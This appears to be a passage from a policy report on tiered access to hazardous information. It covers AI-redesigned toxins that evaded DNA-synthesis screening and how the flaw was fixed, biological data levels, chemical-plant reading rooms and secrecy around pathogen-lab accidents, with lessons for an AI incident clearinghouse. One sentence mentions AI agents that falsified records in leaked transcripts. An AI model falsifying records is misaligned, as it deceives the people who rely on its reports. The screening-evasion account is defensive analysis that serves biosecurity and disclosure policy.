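The board stated that it strongly supported unrestricted communication of research as a general principle (NSABB, 2012). Nobody is publicly known to have used either paper to cause harm since then. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the risk, because even the most worried experts expected such misuse to be rare.

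### The protein-design study

Laboratories that need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from specialised companies, which use software to screen orders for DNA that encodes toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. The software mostly looks for similarity to known sequences.

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them. They began with thousands of redesigned versions of ricin, a plant toxin. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that these versions passed undetected through the screening systems of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

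Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full study in *Science* in October 2025, and Horvitz summarises it in *The Paraphrase Project*. The team started with 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses, and generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand versions of each. They used software to predict the shapes of about 70,000 proteins, since a version that keeps the original shape is more likely to keep its function. They then ran the sequences through four screening tools.

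The tools varied widely before the repair. On a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann said that in some cases they flagged barely any of the versions most likely to work. In a review of the field, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that detection of those versions rose to 97% after the repair.

The study was done entirely on computers, so it could not show that any redesigned toxin would be toxic. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later tested the approach in the laboratory with harmless proteins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025). They concluded that the design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein to escape detection and still work. The flaw was therefore probably less dangerous in 2025 than the first results suggested, though better design tools could change that.

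### The confidential repair

The researchers followed the software security practice of fixing a flaw before publishing it. They first told a few trusted contacts, including White House officials, and then assembled a response team of screening companies and biosecurity experts. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work on testing methods and fixes.

They also had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, suggested including people who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Withholding the details from these people would add little protection, since they could soon work them out themselves, and they might be able to help. A clearinghouse could use the same test when choosing experts to consult about an incident, although it would still have to consider their motives.

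In July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and how to get the updated software. A first version of the paper appeared that December and left out many of the sensitive details.

Wittmann said the major screening platforms had an initial fix within a week or two of the discovery, but the team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. Some experts they consulted wanted everything published, and others wanted as little as possible. When the team submitted a version to *Science* without the most sensitive parts, the peer reviewers asked for some of them, so the team designed an access system.

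### How the IBBIS access system works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, runs the system. The authors decided what to restrict by asking how much each item would help an attacker. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the authors, explained on the podcast how they sorted the restricted material into three tiers.

| Material | Who can get it | Why the authors restricted it |
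|---|---|---|
| The paper, its published supplement and general results | Anyone | They did not restrict it |
| The redesigned protein sequences | Approved applicants | They save an attacker the work of producing them |
| The sequences with their screening results | Approved applicants | They also show which sequences the software missed |
| The code that produced and tested the sequences | Approved applicants | It gives an attacker the whole process ready-made |

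A single yes-or-no screening result is harmless, but an attacker who had the results for thousands of sequences would know which ones to try. An incident record can have the same problem if it lists many attempted prompts and marks the few that succeeded.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Alexanian said the designers borrowed from DNA companies' customer checks and focused on reasons to exclude people. Most applicants with a real purpose should therefore get in. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why, which partly answers Racaniello's concern about unknown scientists. IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply if they think those reasons are wrong.

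Approved applicants sign an agreement tailored to the material, including a promise not to disclose it. The research team gave IBBIS an endowment that is meant to pay for storage and reviews permanently. They modelled the endowment on Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over.

The system also has provisions for releasing material when the risk falls, though Microsoft's description gives neither a schedule nor a test for doing so. Better screening could make release safer. Better design tools could too, even while increasing the overall danger, because an attacker who can easily produce new sequences gains little from an old list. A review would need to check both screening and design tools.

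The access system let the authors publish more. Alexanian said the 2025 paper restored a lot of information that the 2024 version had left out. An author or official who has nowhere to put the most sensitive parts may cut too much from the public version as a precaution. A clearinghouse with a secure tier might likewise find it easier to publish detailed summaries.

### What is still unknown about the scheme

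Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused or how long decisions take. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how strict the scheme is or how much it is used. Annual counts would not help an attacker, so there is no good security reason to withhold them.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up paper, used the same scheme, withholding its supplementary data and directing requests to IBBIS. But many of the same people wrote both papers, so this is only weak evidence that the scheme appeals to others.

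Criticism of the scheme seems scarce, but its lack of independence is an obvious weakness. Microsoft led the study, the authors funded IBBIS, which controls access, and an IBBIS staff member was one of the authors. A scientist who suspected an error would have to request the evidence from an organisation that helped produce the paper. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but a rejected applicant can appeal only to IBBIS. Sending appeals to an outside panel would be an easy improvement.

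Depending on its wording, the promise of non-disclosure could also prevent critics from reporting mistakes they find in the restricted data. They need to be able to describe a mistake publicly without reproducing the sequences. A clearinghouse could write this permission into its agreements with researchers, perhaps with a short review before publication that can remove only hazardous details.

IBBIS also has fewer powers than a government. If a recipient leaks the data, it can refuse them further access or invoke its agreement with them, but it can't retrieve a file that has spread. The arrangement therefore seems reasonable for sequences that probably wouldn't work in a laboratory, but much less so for a confirmed method of causing a pandemic.

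### Why the second attempt went better

In 2011 the board specified which details to remove from the bird flu papers before anyone had built a way to share them selectively. The journals waited while officials looked for one, but the officials found none and the redaction plan failed. The protein study had a gatekeeper, access tiers and funding in place before it was published. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

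The protein study was also an easier case. Its authors wanted to restrict the data, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka disagreed with the government's request. The screening companies had already repaired their software. A Swiss nonprofit holds the files, so nobody can demand them from it under the American Freedom of Information Act. The system's success in 2025 therefore doesn't show that it would have worked for the bird flu papers.

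California's exemption for incident reports already solves the problem that records requests posed in 2011. But the state office might have no clear authority to give a dangerous report to a university laboratory that asked to study it, even under a signed agreement. The legislature could fix this by letting the office share specified material with vetted researchers without giving up the exemption.

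The screening industry is now trying to avoid inventing a new process for every flaw. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium that has prepared data-sharing agreements and is setting up a permanent working group. They note that a flaw in one screening tool often affects others because the tools depend on the same biological knowledge and public databases. AI developers face a similar problem with prompts that work on several companies' models, and could sign similar data-sharing agreements before the next incident.

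### Graded access to biological data

Several recent proposals would apply tiered access to data before anyone uses it to train an AI model. The most detailed, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), divides data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition for access |
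|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
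| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their code and receive only results that someone has checked. British health researchers already use such systems for patient records.

A clearinghouse could offer something similar for large collections of transcripts, such as those from the Hugging Face break-in. Without keeping a copy of the stolen credentials or attack code, a second team could count how often the agents falsified records. This would work less well for a short recipe, because a researcher can remember it after reading it.

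There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. Bloomfield and colleagues report that two biological models did worse on certain virus tasks when their developers left viral data out of training. One of them improved when researchers later trained it on viruses that infect people. This is also a risk, because anyone with the data and a downloadable model could do the same.

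The proposal therefore covers only newly created data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, argues that redacting data already on the internet would probably be futile and could harm useful research. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced.

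Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses that need testing. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If models can learn dangerous things from data at the lower levels, the boundaries are in the wrong places. A clearinghouse's tiers could also end up in the wrong places as models get better at filling in missing steps, so the clearinghouse would need to retest old redactions against new models.

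The proposal is stricter than the IBBIS scheme about how gatekeepers should behave. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write clear rules that apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want this partly because of complaints about the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months to decide, and scientists find their refusals difficult or impossible to appeal.

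### Emergencies and gatekeepers

Restrictions could do the most damage at the start of an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for pathogens that are causing a significant, continuing outbreak, but someone would first have to recognise that the outbreak met that description. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Vaccine developers were using early data on the virus before the WHO declared a pandemic in March, so even a short wait for a committee could have slowed them down.

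The essay supports the proposal overall but asks for an exception that doesn't depend on slow deliberation. One option is to open the data automatically when a health agency reports an unexplained cluster of cases, and let the board restore the restrictions later. This would sometimes release data unnecessarily. For AI incidents, a safer version would automatically send an urgent report to named defenders, such as other developers and hospitals, and leave publication for later.

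*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies a similar approach to the models themselves. It sorts tools into four risk levels and recommends full public release only for the lowest. For the other three, the checks depend on both the risk and the type of access. Using a model through its developer's website or programming interface requires lighter checks than downloading it, because the developer can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place.

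A clearinghouse could make the same distinction between reading and copying. It might let a researcher with modest credentials read a record on a monitored computer, but require much stronger checks before providing a copy. Carter and Butchello also stress fair access for legitimate users in varied circumstances, which matters for small institutions that can't afford to build a secure laboratory.

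CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, intends to require stricter verification for users of the riskier features of its pandemic preparedness platform. Many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose hazardous findings, so in October 2025 a RAND research centre proposed a two-part assessment to help scientists and funders make that decision.

It is less clear who should run these systems. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that developers can't manage access well until security experts explain which threats to prevent. Without that, nobody can say which tools need restrictions, who should control them or who should qualify for access. It adds that several federal agencies share responsibility for biosecurity, so the United States would need a joint task force or a new agency. The protein study partly avoided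 this problem by stating the harm feared from each tier.

A researcher who needs data from several agencies must meet each agency's access conditions. Judd (2026) proposes replacing the incompatible access requirements for federally funded biological data with a single data-use agreement, and linking the separate collections. AI incident reports could become just as scattered, since California and New York each have an office and a federal system may follow. If those offices agreed now on one application and one contract, a researcher studying a flaw that appeared in both states would need approval only once.

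## Chemical accident scenarios: reading rooms for the public

The access schemes for biological data are meant for specialists, but the people who most need to know what could go wrong at a chemical plant are nearby residents. American law lets anyone read a plant's worst-case accident scenario, but usually only on paper in a government reading room.

### What a plant must disclose

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Congress responded with several laws, including the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments require plants that hold large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals to submit a risk management plan to the authorities, and the public must be able to see it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme. By 2000 about 15,000 plants had filed plans.

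The most sensitive part of a plan is the "off-site consequence analysis". *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), a proposed rule from the EPA and Department of Justice, lists what this analysis contains. For the worst case, the plant assumes that it releases the largest amount of a chemical held in any single tank or pipe, normally in a light wind. It then estimates how far the dangerous effects would reach and how many people live within that distance, and notes whether there are schools, parks or homes in the area. A second scenario describes a more likely accident. Neither scenario includes an estimate of how likely the accident is.

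A single plan offers little help to someone who wants to cause an accident. The form covers which types of safety device a plant uses, for example, but not where they are. Putting thousands of plans in one searchable database is more dangerous, because an attacker could then sort the plants by the number of people at risk. This is mostly an attention hazard, since it helps someone choose a target but doesn't provide a method.

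EPA wanted the public to read the plans. According to its *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000), the agency chose to rely partly on publicity to make plants safer instead of ordering specific new safety measures. It designed the form so the answers would fit a database and intended to put the plans online, as nearly all members of an advisory subcommittee had recommended.

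### Why Congress intervened

The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could search the database anonymously for targets. In November 1998, the EPA dropped its plan to post the casualty figures. By then, the FBI, the CIA, a fire chiefs' association and members of Congress had been raising concerns for nearly a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Won't Post Chemical Casualty Data on Internet*.

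Even so, recent changes to the Freedom of Information Act seemed to oblige EPA to give the electronic database to anyone who requested it, and the requester could then have posted it. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) prevented this by exempting the analyses from such requests for at least a year. In the meantime the government had to assess how much posting them would increase the risk of terrorism and how much disclosure would improve safety, then write rules based on the results. The rules had to let any member of the public read paper copies for a limited number of plants anywhere in the country.

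The 1999 Act restricts sharing the documents more than sharing the facts in them. Officials may not hand out the restricted sections of a plan, give access to EPA's database or publish a state or national ranking of named plants based on the analyses. Wilful violations carry criminal penalties of up to $1 million for a year's offences. But state and local officials may describe a plant's worst case in their own words. A plant may also release its own analysis to anyone, and officials may then share it.

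### The two assessments

The President asked the Department of Justice to assess the risk and EPA to assess the benefit. Each agency therefore studied the problem it was responsible for preventing and concluded that the problem was serious.

The Department of Justice (2000) found a "real and credible" risk that terrorists would try to cause a chemical release, and warned that the accident scenario data would offer them "one-stop shopping" for targets. Nobody had yet succeeded at an American plant, but twice in two years law enforcement had caught domestic groups plotting such a release. The department considered the internet the riskiest way to share the data because readers are anonymous. Requiring readers to identify themselves would discourage some people with bad intentions.

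EPA began with the accidents already happening at plants in the programme, which had reported about 1,900 serious ones in five years, with 33 deaths, 8,300 injuries and more than $1 billion in direct damage. The agency couldn't measure the effect of publishing the analyses because most were not yet public, so it looked at the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factories' toxic emissions. Reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988, while industrial production had risen by 28%. Beierle (2003) notes that the fall surprised many people because the inventory was originally meant to improve understanding of the risks.

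EPA also found that plants named in the press as the worst polluters had cut their emissions significantly more than others. It concluded that publishing the accident scenarios would probably lead to fewer and less severe accidents.

Some commenters on the proposed rule rejected the comparison. They argued that factories release emissions routinely, whereas a worst-case accident is hypothetical, and that economic incentives and other regulations could explain most of the fall in emissions. EPA accepted that several factors had contributed. The worst polluters also had the most room to improve, although EPA saw a similar pattern at plants with low emissions and bad press. This is decent evidence that publicity changes what companies do, but only weak evidence that it prevents rare accidents.

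Neither agency quantified its side of the balance, and several commenters called this a fundamental flaw. The Department of Justice and EPA replied in their final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), that the data for such an estimate barely existed. An AI clearinghouse would have the same difficulty, but it could at least publish its reasoning on both sides, as the agencies did.

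### Who may see what

The final rule took effect on 4 August 2000. It created a tiered system, most of which still applies.

| Reader | What they can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, online | Whether an address might be within reach of an accident at one of the plants | The answer doesn't name the plant |
| Anyone, in a federal reading room | The full analysis on paper | Photo identification; notes but no copies; ten plants a month, plus any that could affect the area where the reader lives or works |
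| State and local officials | The full analysis, for official use | They may not hand out copies |
| Local residents, through emergency planners or the fire service | The full analysis for local plants, if officials choose to show it | Reading only |
| Qualified researchers | The analyses, through EPA | They may not pass them on |

The eCFR's *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* requires at least 50 reading rooms across the country. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 analyses. A group of 125 people could do it in a year, and the important figures for each plant would fit on a line or two of a notebook. But they would all have to show identification, which makes the scheme unattractive to terrorists.

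Logomasini (2010) complained in *Freedom of Information or Right to Terrorize* that the rule still made the information available to nearly anyone. That is true of the information about any single plant, but the rule protects the whole collection much better, and the FBI had been worried about the collection.

EPA found that many local officials would not obtain the analyses or talk about them because they feared being penalised for an accidental disclosure, even though the law punishes only wilful ones. Some places also have no working local emergency planning committee to ask. A 2023 survey cited in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status.

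### How much people used the information

Neither agency appears to have published how many people visit the reading rooms or who they are. The agencies could easily count visitors, since staff check identification.

Indirect evidence suggests that few people visit the reading rooms. Before the rooms opened, EPA found that local committees received about 3,500 requests a year for their paper records on hazardous chemicals, or roughly one per committee. By contrast, Scorecard, a website that ranked polluters using the emissions inventory, had more than half a million page views a month. The 1999 Act also required almost every plant to hold a public meeting or post a notice about its analysis. According to early reports, very few people came to the meetings, even when invited individually.

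Visiting a reading room takes more effort than any of these. In 2008 the Department of Justice told visitors to its rooms to book at least seven days ahead. EPA acknowledges in its 2026 proposal that even large states have few rooms, which are generally not close to the plants.

EPA staff, who had the whole database, found in a preliminary analysis that 125 plants each put at least a million people at risk, according to EHS Today's *What If Terrorists Target U.S. Chemical Plants?*. GAO (2003) also published counts of plants grouped by the number of people each threatened. The 1999 Act allows this because it bans rankings only of identified plants. Totals like these can show the public how large a problem is without giving anyone a list of targets.

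Campaigners used such figures to argue that the plants needed better protection. The Department of Justice was due to report to Congress on the plants' vulnerability by August 2000, the month the reading-room rule took effect. Center for Effective Government's *Public Still At Risk of Chemical Plant Attack* (2002) describes how the department missed the deadline and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. The government had restricted public access on schedule but was late in studying how to make the plants more secure. A clearinghouse could make the same mistake if it restricted a record and then treated the problem as solved.

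### The public data tool

The 1999 Act restricts only the accident analyses, but for years EPA limited access to the rest of the plans too. ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* reports that the agency had stopped supplying plans directly to the public and wanted to remove worst-case details from their executive summaries, which the Act had left unrestricted.

In 2017 EPA required plants to give basic information about their chemical hazards to anyone who asked. It withdrew the requirement in 2019, citing the Department of Justice's 2000 assessment. In 2024 it restored the requirement for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, a distance that covers 90% of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals.

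On 1 March 2024 EPA also launched the Risk Management Public Data Tool, a website with a map of the plants, the chemicals they held and their accident histories, but not the restricted analyses. EPA took it offline in April 2025. EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reports that the tool covered nearly 12,000 plants and that the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds.

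The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a group that archives government data, had already copied the plans in late 2024, and its *Risk Management Plans* now lets anyone search them. A coalition of campaigners also offers a map of the plants and their distance from schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. A determined attacker would probably find these copies, but a resident who looked only on EPA's website would not, so the removal hindered the public more than attackers.

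In February 2026, EPA proposed to restore the tool without its map and to allow searches only by county or plant name. Plants would no longer have to answer requests themselves. EPA also asked for comments on removing the tool permanently, but acknowledged that this might violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post records that people request repeatedly.

According to the proposal, EPA knows of no new data linking publication of the plans to crime. The proposal also cites a database of attacks on chemical plants that, excluding transport and pipelines, contains no terrorist event in North America after the 1970s. This evidence is somewhat reassuring about publishing chemical names and accident histories, but it reveals much less about the risk of publishing the worst-case analyses, because the government has never put them online.

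In their comments, the Heritage Foundation (2026) argued that too much transparency can undermine security, while EDGI (2026) argued that EPA had not justified limiting the information. The tool was still offline on 22 July 2026, when EPA last updated its page *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*.

### What an AI clearinghouse could copy

A reading room would suit AI incident records that are dangerous mainly in bulk, such as several hundred reports that together show which companies' safeguards fail most often, and against what. Visitors could study a few reports at a time, and nobody could download the set. Paper is also harder to steal in quantity than a networked file, which matters because intruders got into a separate federal chemical security database in 2024.

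Like the secure computer systems for biological data, the room would not protect a short recipe or prompt, so staff would have to remove such passages first. The room would also exclude many of the people with the best reasons to visit, because researchers who study AI failures work all over the world.

The special access for neighbours is the hardest part to copy. A chemical plant endangers people within a calculable distance, so the government can show residents information about every local plant and limit what they see about the rest. The danger from an AI system has no such boundary. In the toxic gas case, the potential victims might never have used the chatbot or heard of the company that made it.

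A clearinghouse could offer something like the address search to organisations that use AI. A hospital, for instance, could enter the model and version it runs and learn whether a serious flaw was still unfixed. But while there are millions of addresses, there are so few widely used models that an attacker could check them all in minutes. The clearinghouse would therefore have to confirm that each applicant was really a customer, probably with the developer's help. People at risk from a model they don't use would still have to rely on the public summary, which is a strong reason to make it informative.

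The 1999 Act's distinction between documents and facts would need changing too. Letting officials describe a chemical plant's worst case in their own words is fairly safe, but paraphrased instructions may work as well as the original. An AI law would have to restrict specific content, such as working prompts and weapons instructions, and leave officials free to discuss everything else. The clearinghouse could also give them an approved summary of each incident so they wouldn't stay silent for fear of a penalty.

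## Laboratory accidents with dangerous pathogens: closed reports and annual totals

People who live near an American chemical plant can read its worst-case accident scenario in a reading room, but those who live near a laboratory that works with anthrax or Ebola have no similar right to read its accident reports. The federal government instead publishes national totals once a year, much as California plans to do for AI incidents.

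### What laboratories must report

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the program with the Department of Agriculture (USDA).

Laboratories must immediately report every theft, loss and release. A loss means a laboratory can't account for some of its material. A release is any event that exposes a worker or lets material past the main containment barriers, so a needle stick counts even if nobody falls ill. The duty also applies to hospital and veterinary laboratories that never registered with the programme but find a listed pathogen in a sample.

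Congress wrote the secrecy rules in 2002, the year after the anthrax letter attacks. The rules, in subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, restrict some records much more tightly than others.

| Record | What federal agencies must withhold from a citizen who requests it |
|---|---|
| Report of a theft, loss or release | All of it |
| Registration and transfer documents | All of them |
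| Any record describing security at a particular site | The passages that describe it |
| Inspection report | The laboratory's name, location and pathogens, if the agency decides that releasing them would endanger public health or safety |
| Summaries and statistics | Nothing, as far as this law is concerned |

An official has to consider whether releasing the name in an inspection report would be dangerous, but a report of a torn glove is automatically secret. This difference is hard to explain on security grounds, because inspectors are more likely than an injured worker to describe a weakness that a thief could use.

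The law covers only disclosures under the Freedom of Information Act, so agencies can still publish details voluntarily. It gives them no authority to withhold anything from Congress. If a pathogen release threatens public health, HHS must alert state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public.

### What the annual totals show

The Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report appears to be the one published in September 2025, which covers 2024. It records no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. The 230 registered laboratories reported 83 of the releases, and non-registered ones reported the other 190. The releases exposed workers to a pathogen or toxin in 231 cases. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and none of the releases made anyone ill.

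Exposures are fairly common, but serious consequences are rare. Of the 945 people, 876 worked at non-registered laboratories, so an ordinary hospital laboratory may need more help than a high-security one. The nine losses were less alarming than they sound, since eight were record-keeping problems and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth.

The Federal Select Agent Program counted 177 releases in 2021, and the count rose by about half over the next three years, but the totals don't show why. Laboratories may have had more accidents or become better at reporting them. They also identified far more listed pathogens and toxins in samples, 1,484 in 2024 compared with 917 in 2021, which could explain most of the rise.

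The 2024 report doesn't name any laboratory that had a release or any pathogen that escaped. It gives six examples of causes, such as spills and animal bites, but not how often each occurred.

Readers also cannot tell whether the same laboratories keep having accidents. According to the report, the people who received medical checks came from 41 registered and 190 non-registered laboratories, a total of 231, but only 224 releases led to any checks. The programme seems to have counted reports as laboratories. The 83 reports from registered laboratories could therefore have come from 83 laboratories or only a few.

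Congress has received better information. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021), which covers 2020, breaks down that year's 158 releases by cause.

| Cause of release in 2020 | Registered laboratories | Non-registered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment | 8 | 84 |
| Equipment failure | 19 | 0 |
| Spill | 16 | 1 |
| Failure of protective clothing or equipment | 13 | 0 |
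| Needle stick or similar injury | 12 | 1 |
| Departure from standard procedures | 2 | 3 |
| Failure to kill or remove the pathogen | 2 | 0 |
| Animal bite, escaped animal or failed decontamination | 3 | 0 |

(The first column adds up to more than the 69 reports from registered laboratories because six of them gave two causes.)

These figures suggest that accidents at non-registered laboratories mostly happen when staff handle samples on an open bench before they know what is in them, while those at registered laboratories, where staff know what they are handling, involve equipment, spills and needles. The report to Congress suggests that some laboratories had more than one accident, since 122 releases led to medical checks at only 102 laboratories.

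All of this could help a safety officer without helping a thief. The agencies evidently agreed, because they released the report under the Freedom of Information Act to Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group. The group's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at U.S. Labs* describes similar reports for 2018 and 2019. So there seems to be no security reason to leave the number of releases from each cause out of the public report.

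### What journalists found

In 2014 and 2015, USA Today used records requests to investigate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. *Hundreds of bioterror lab mishaps cloaked in secrecy* (Young, 2014) described five incidents in which workers were infected or became sick, though all recovered. In another incident, a cow caught brucellosis from a research facility next to its herd, and regulators suspended the research and ordered a $425,000 fine. That information would clearly have been useful to the owner of a neighbouring herd.

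The larger investigation, which followed in May 2015, found hundreds of mistakes, violations and near misses, according to barfblog's *Inside America's secretive biolabs*. Infected mice had escaped, vials had gone missing, and a university had repeatedly sent cattle from its vaccine experiments to slaughter for human consumption. More than 100 laboratories had faced secret federal sanctions, and regulators had let them keep experimenting while they failed inspections, sometimes for years (WKYC, carrying a later USA Today story).

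The laboratories whose permits regulators had secretly suspended included one of the CDC's own. The newspaper learned this only by winning an appeal under the Freedom of Information Act. Rutgers quotes its biosafety expert Richard Ebright, who saw "no security rationale" for hiding the names of suspended laboratories. He seems to be right in this case, because the CDC is well known to keep dangerous pathogens, and knowing about a suspension wouldn't help a thief reach them. The secrecy did spare the CDC, which helps run the programme, from having to explain why its own laboratory had broken the rules.

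*CDC Keeps Secret Its Mishaps With Deadly Germs* (Young, 2017) found that the CDC also took nearly two years to release a set of its own incident reports. Staff blacked out the names of pathogens and often the whole description of what had happened. One passage left readable describes a scientist in a full-body protective suit whose air hose had suddenly disconnected "again". The word "again" indicates that this failure had happened before, which is more information about recurring failures than the 2024 annual report gives.

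The University of Hawaii cited the secrecy law as one reason for refusing to release safety records, although the law applies only to certain federal agencies and the university is a state institution (Hawai'i Free Press' *Inside Univ of Hawaii's secretive biolab* (2015)).

### The anthrax shipments

On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC it had found live anthrax spores in a sample that the Army had shipped as dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which killed anthrax with radiation so that other laboratories could safely use it to develop defences. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found live spores in 17 of the 33 batches that Dugway still had in stock. GAO later put the total at 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. U.S. Forces Korea said the concentrations were extremely low and no infections resulted.

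The CDC had already cited Dugway in 2007 for shipping anthrax that an "experimental" chemical treatment had failed to kill (Fox 13, *Reports Utah Army lab that sent live anthrax samples was previously cited*, 2015). Staff had apparently ignored their own tests, which showed that the bacteria were still growing. After the 2015 discovery, the HHS inspector general said Dugway had been cited repeatedly for safety violations, Federal News Network reported.

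If the 2007 citation had been published, an attacker would have learned that an Army biodefence site handled anthrax and that one way of killing it didn't work. Neither fact helps anyone grow or spread the bacteria. But laboratories that bought Dugway's samples would have had a reason to test them.

That might not have prevented the later failures, which involved radiation instead of chemicals. The Army's investigators couldn't tell whether better tests would have caught the surviving spores at the time. But a Pentagon review concluded that scientists lacked the technical information to develop fully effective ways of killing spores and checking the results (The Scientist's *Anthrax Sent in Error to 86 Labs*). Published accounts of each failure would have added to what they knew.

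### Reports about the regulators

Findings about the inspectors stayed private too. In July 2011 the HHS inspector general reported that the CDC's inspectors "did not effectively monitor and enforce" some laboratory rules. *U.S. CDC lab inspectors may have risked public safety* (Morgan, 2014) reports that the public learned of this three years later. The finding was embarrassing for the CDC but wouldn't have helped someone steal a pathogen.

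GAO published a more sensitive finding in 2026. In fiscal years 2022 to 2025, federal agencies sold apparent resellers surplus laboratory equipment that could be used maliciously, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*. Publishing the finding might point a buyer towards such sales, but it also gives Congress a reason to demand tighter controls on them.

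Secrecy was easier to justify for another group of audits. Between 2008 and 2010 the inspector general repeatedly found that CDC laboratories had failed to secure dangerous pathogens (Security Magazine's *CDC Bioterror Labs Cited for Security Flaws*). Describing a faulty lock or a gap in the access controls would be hazardous until somebody fixed the flaw. The inspector general could still have published the number of weaknesses and, later, whether the CDC had fixed them.

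### The case for hiding names

Defenders of the secrecy rules worry first about thieves. A national list showing which laboratory holds which pathogen would save an outsider a lot of searching. As with the chemical plants, the whole collection is more dangerous than any single entry. This is a good reason to protect the programme's database, but a much weaker one for protecting an individual accident report. Hiding the locations also doesn't stop insiders, who already know where the pathogens are. Investigators implicated one such insider, a scientist at an Army laboratory, in the 2001 anthrax attacks.

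There is little evidence on whether naming laboratories leads to theft. Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007) named a research institute in Albuquerque where a monkey with plague had bitten a worker, and a CDC site in Fort Collins where vials of a potential biological weapon had broken. No theft seems to have followed. The programme counted no thefts at any laboratory in 2019, 2020, 2021 or 2024. But thefts are so rare that a few years without one can't show that naming laboratories is safe, and secrecy may be part of the reason there were none.

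The other worry is that public blame would discourage reporting. Daniel Sosin, who ran the CDC's side of the programme in 2016, said that naming laboratories could make them reluctant to disclose incidents (WKYC). Reporting is compulsory, and an institution that breaks the rules can be fined up to $500,000. But the worry is still plausible, because often only the person wearing a torn glove knows that it tore.

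However, Sosin doesn't seem to have offered any data, and Dugway's record doesn't support private reporting. The public couldn't read Dugway's incident reports, yet the Army found that leaders there blamed outsiders or "downplayed the seriousness of the incidents" when they reported to their superiors, perhaps because they feared their commanders more than the newspapers.

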